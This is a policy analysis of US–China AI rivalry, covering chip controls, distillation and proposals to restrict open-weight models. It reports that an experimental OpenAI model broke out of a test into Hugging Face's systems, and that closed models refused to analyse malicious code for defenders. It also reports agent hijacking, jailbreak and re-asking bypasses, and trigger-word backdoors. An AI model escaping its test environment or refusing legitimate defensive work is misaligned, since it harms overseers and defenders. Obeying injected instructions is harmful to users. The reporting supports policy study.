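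The controls limited Chinese developers, mostly by making good chips scarcer and more awkward to use, but did not cut them off from the best chips entirely. By 2026 China's own policy was also limiting its chip supply, and loosening the American rules would not necessarily have sent many more chips to China.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Amodei judged in January 2025 that V3 performed nearly as well as American models 7 to 10 months older. Early in 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that they trailed American models on almost every benchmark. On software engineering and cybersecurity, the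 best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. The estimates don't support the idea that China was about to catch up, or that the controls were steadily widening the gap. Even a steady gap in months can matter more if progress speeds up, because each month then brings a larger difference in ability. American companies also keep some of their best models private, as Heim and Huang point out, so comparisons of public models may understate their lead.

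Amodei's prediction about the crossover point held up poorly. During 2025 Alibaba, Moonshot (the Chinese company behind the Kimi models) and several others released good reasoning models, even as American companies spent far more on the new kind of training. He would have been more accurate if he had predicted only that a few American companies would keep the very best models. Many companies can be several months behind and still make models that are good enough for most customers.

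### How much came from distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain how Chinese companies kept up with fewer chips. It lets a developer skip some of the expensive work that produced those answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models, against the company's terms of service. CSIS finds the evidence quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. That doesn't prove deliberate copying, since the models could also have learned to do this from the many ChatGPT answers on the web.

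Anthropic gave more specific evidence in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of those exchanges, roughly 1%, to DeepSeek. Anthropic can see who uses its service, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and we can't tell from the number of exchanges how much they improved those companies' models.

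In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. It is one, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. There isn't enough public evidence to tell who is right.

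If the official is right, China's progress is weaker evidence of what its developers could do alone with few chips, which undercuts the argument that scarcity made them more innovative. But chip controls would also leave open an important way of catching up. A company needs far fewer chips to learn from a finished model than to develop the same abilities itself, and it can collect the model's answers over the internet. It would still need chips to train its own model on those answers and to serve its users.

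## Should the United States restrict open-weight models, American or Chinese?

Proposals to restrict open-weight models include limiting what American developers publish, barring Americans from using Chinese models, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. These policies have different supporters and address different dangers.

Congress came closest to limiting American releases in 2024, when the ENFORCE Act nearly became part of the annual defence law. The act would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of the most capable open-weight models (Ball, 2025, *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*). Support for barring Chinese models comes mainly from China hawks in Congress, though the Trump administration has considered a narrow ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the best-known supporter of compulsory testing, wants it to cover open and closed models from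 every country.

### Bills and reports against Chinese models

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the broadest ban nine days after R1's release. His bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would make it illegal to import AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, or to export any to China. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research with a Chinese university or company, and fine companies that did so up to $100 million. TechInformed (2025) interprets the import ban as covering anyone who downloads R1, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

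In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), Hawley justifies his bill by saying that money and data flowing into Chinese AI will ultimately be used against the United States. This is a stronger argument against DeepSeek's app than against its weights, because someone who runs R1 on an American server pays DeepSeek nothing and sends it no data. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, object that the bill would harm American research. Congress has not passed it.

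In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published a bipartisan report on DeepSeek. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee's leaders accuse the company of passing Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and manipulating information to suit the party. The passages about data collection that CyberScoop quotes concern DeepSeek's website and app, so they don't apply to a company running its own copy of the weights. The committee also wanted new limits on exporting AI models to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). Such limits would be a problem for American open-weight models, because a developer can't publish weights openly and also keep them from China.

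The chairmen of two House committees then investigated American companies that use Chinese models, and published their findings in November 2026. One example was Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and that Airbnb had paid no Chinese developer.

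The chairmen propose much narrower restrictions than Hawley's ban. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They also want an American open-weight initiative. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists among its findings that the country "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance customers want, a point on which the chairmen agree with Ng.

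### Censorship and security in tests

The April 2025 report found that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases, according to The Federalist's *AI company DeepSeek funnels American user data to Red China* (2025). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has since used a narrower measure, the share of the party's talking points that a model's answers match. CAISI found that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, matched about 26% of them in Chinese but only 7% in English. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as R1-0528, an update of R1.

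These results support Ng's claim that models reflect the values of their country of origin. They also suggest the effect depends heavily on the language used. An American company whose customers ask about refunds in English will rarely encounter it.

The security results are more worrying for businesses. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's attempts to hijack AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email or running code. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's training to refuse, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

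CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking's low censorship in English, so there is little reason to dismiss its tests as propaganda. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

The House chairmen also warn of flaws that ordinary tests would miss. A developer could in principle train a model to write insecure code only when certain words appear. CAISI found weak defences in DeepSeek's models, but that is not evidence of sabotage. Hidden flaws are hard to rule out in any model whose training data is secret, including an American one, but there is more reason to worry when the developer answers to a rival government. This is a good argument for keeping Chinese models out of military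 systems and power grids, but a much weaker one for stopping Airbnb from using Qwen to answer questions about bookings.

### Dependence on Beijing and on Washington

The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. A House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be even harder to remove, since companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Chinese government leverage over other countries.

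The comparison with Huawei fits future models better than those already downloaded. Airbnb can keep running its copy of Qwen whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides, but it has no guarantee of getting the next version. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

In October 2026 China proposed new export controls on AI. The column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* in The Straits Times (2026) took the proposal as a sign that Beijing wanted to show it could cut off its open models, but was not doing so. In August, Webster (2026) had argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government was still deciding how to balance openness against control.

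The proposal exposes a weakness in Ng's comparison of open models with Linux. Nobody can take away existing copies of either. But if one company drops out, programmers in many countries can keep improving Linux, whereas very few organisations have the chips and data to train a successor to Qwen.

Four months earlier, the United States had given foreign customers a reason to worry about American models. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement for foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

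The reaction abroad supports what Ng had written about sovereign AI in January. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, quotes EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen calling the order "another wake-up call". Kerry was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance appeared in 2013, and he expects a similar loss of trust, even from a short interruption. He counts 46 governments funding about 135 sovereign AI projects. The order was less than three weeks old when he wrote, so most of these projects must have begun before it, and they show how widespread the distrust already was. The order is still better evidence for Ng than his own example, Biden's diffusion rule, because it actually cut customers off.

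### Why published weights are harder to control

The safety argument against open weights doesn't depend on who made the model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

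The institute also lists benefits, including private hosting and safety research that requires access to the weights, and it does not call for a ban. It is concerned about how soon dangerous abilities reach open models. It found that the best open-weight models of spring and early summer 2026 matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025.

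In September 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it could do this. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but others also found the model unusually capable. The security firm Irregular saw it complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, still places it well behind the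 best closed models.

A delay of about half a year is useful if defenders spend it fixing software. Defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during the limited release of Mythos Preview. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that he doubts American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading. He is right about models no better than GLM-5.3, which attackers can already download. But if an American company published the weights of its best model, attackers would get that model's abilities months earlier. The case for restricting American releases is therefore strong only for the most capable models, which American companies already choose to keep closed.

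### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model's strong results at a low price alarmed investors and officials. The White House considered restricting Chinese open models. It preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

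On 24 July a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to prohibit open weights. The companies concede that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, while accepting legal action against unlawful copying.

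Many of the signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run AI, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models. Google and OpenAI signed only over the following weekend, and Anthropic never did, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. David Sacks, the White House adviser whom Ng quoted that month, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The *Times* also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

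Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement from Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce that danger, and the most dangerous model might be one that China never publishes. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models, but such a ban would not stop them. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing.

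The lobbying report and Amodei's denial can both be true, because penalties for distillation could badly hurt Moonshot and DeepSeek without banning open-weight models as a category.

Mandatory testing could also become a ban in practice. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and try again. Users can remove the filters from an open model, so a strict test would have to judge what the model can do without them. A sufficiently capable model might never pass. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer, and wants testing to show whether they do. He also admits that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

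### Hugging Face and the advantage of attackers

Ng's best example of open models helping defenders is the cyberattack on Hugging Face, which came to light the same month. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

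The incident shows that a downloadable model can help when a closed one refuses, and that closed models can be dangerous too. A few months later, hackers broke into several South Korean banks. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These two cases are not enough to establish whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

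Developers of closed models could also solve Hugging Face's problem by giving trusted defenders versions that refuse less. Hall reports that some already offer special access to researchers who study defence. That would help only if a company could get access before an attack or very quickly during one. An American open-weight model of similar ability would have worked as well as a Chinese one.

In reply to the letter, Amodei argues that attackers may gain more than defenders, especially in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. This is a forecast, and he says testing should decide the matter. But a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, and nobody can distribute a defence against a new disease that quickly. Ng's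 example therefore has little bearing on whether to publish a model with dangerous biological skills.

### Whether American restrictions gave China its lead

No American law in force in January 2025 barred companies from publishing weights, although Ng assumed in his warning that month that the United States was already hampering open models. The ENFORCE Act had failed. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day DeepSeek released R1, and his Action Plan six months later encouraged open models.

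The threat of regulation may still have discouraged some releases. Ball wrote in January 2025 that Meta was the only American company publishing frontier models, and that people in Washington derided the company as often as they praised it. But if such pressure were the main cause, American companies should have recovered once it eased.

Chinese models kept spreading. By September 2025, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. In 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that Chinese models led worldwide usage rankings, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's rankings overstate their share of all AI use, because many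 companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Business strategy explains the American lag better. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that American developers concentrate on closed models to recover the enormous cost of training them. Chinese startups gain attention, investors and staff by publishing their models' weights. Webster adds that these startups have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models. If he is right, American chip controls gave Chinese companies another reason to publish their weights.

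Alibaba's decision to keep its best Qwen models closed points the same way, since no American regulator had any say in it.

Price also matters, though Chinese models are not always cheaper. In September 2025 CAISI found an American model that cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. CAISI reported that by May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

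American companies have published some popular open models since R1, including OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025 and Google's Gemma series. CAISI's figures for Kimi K2 Thinking allow a rough comparison. In its first month, Kimi had about 10% as many downloads as R1 had in its first month, and under 5% as many as gpt-oss:

R1 ≈ Kimi ÷ 0.10 = 10 × Kimi

gpt-oss > Kimi ÷ 0.05 = 20 × Kimi

gpt-oss had at least about twice as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own. Downloads are a crude measure of use, but they suggest that developers had no settled preference for Chinese models and that OpenAI was free to compete when it chose.

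Ng was right that China would come to lead in open models, but American restrictions were probably not the main cause. His warning is more persuasive when applied to future rules. If Congress stopped American companies from publishing models like gpt-oss, developers who wanted open weights would have little choice but to use Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models would do little to help American open-weight developers compete abroad, since foreign customers could keep using Qwen and DeepSeek. American businesses, meanwhile, would pay more for closed models.
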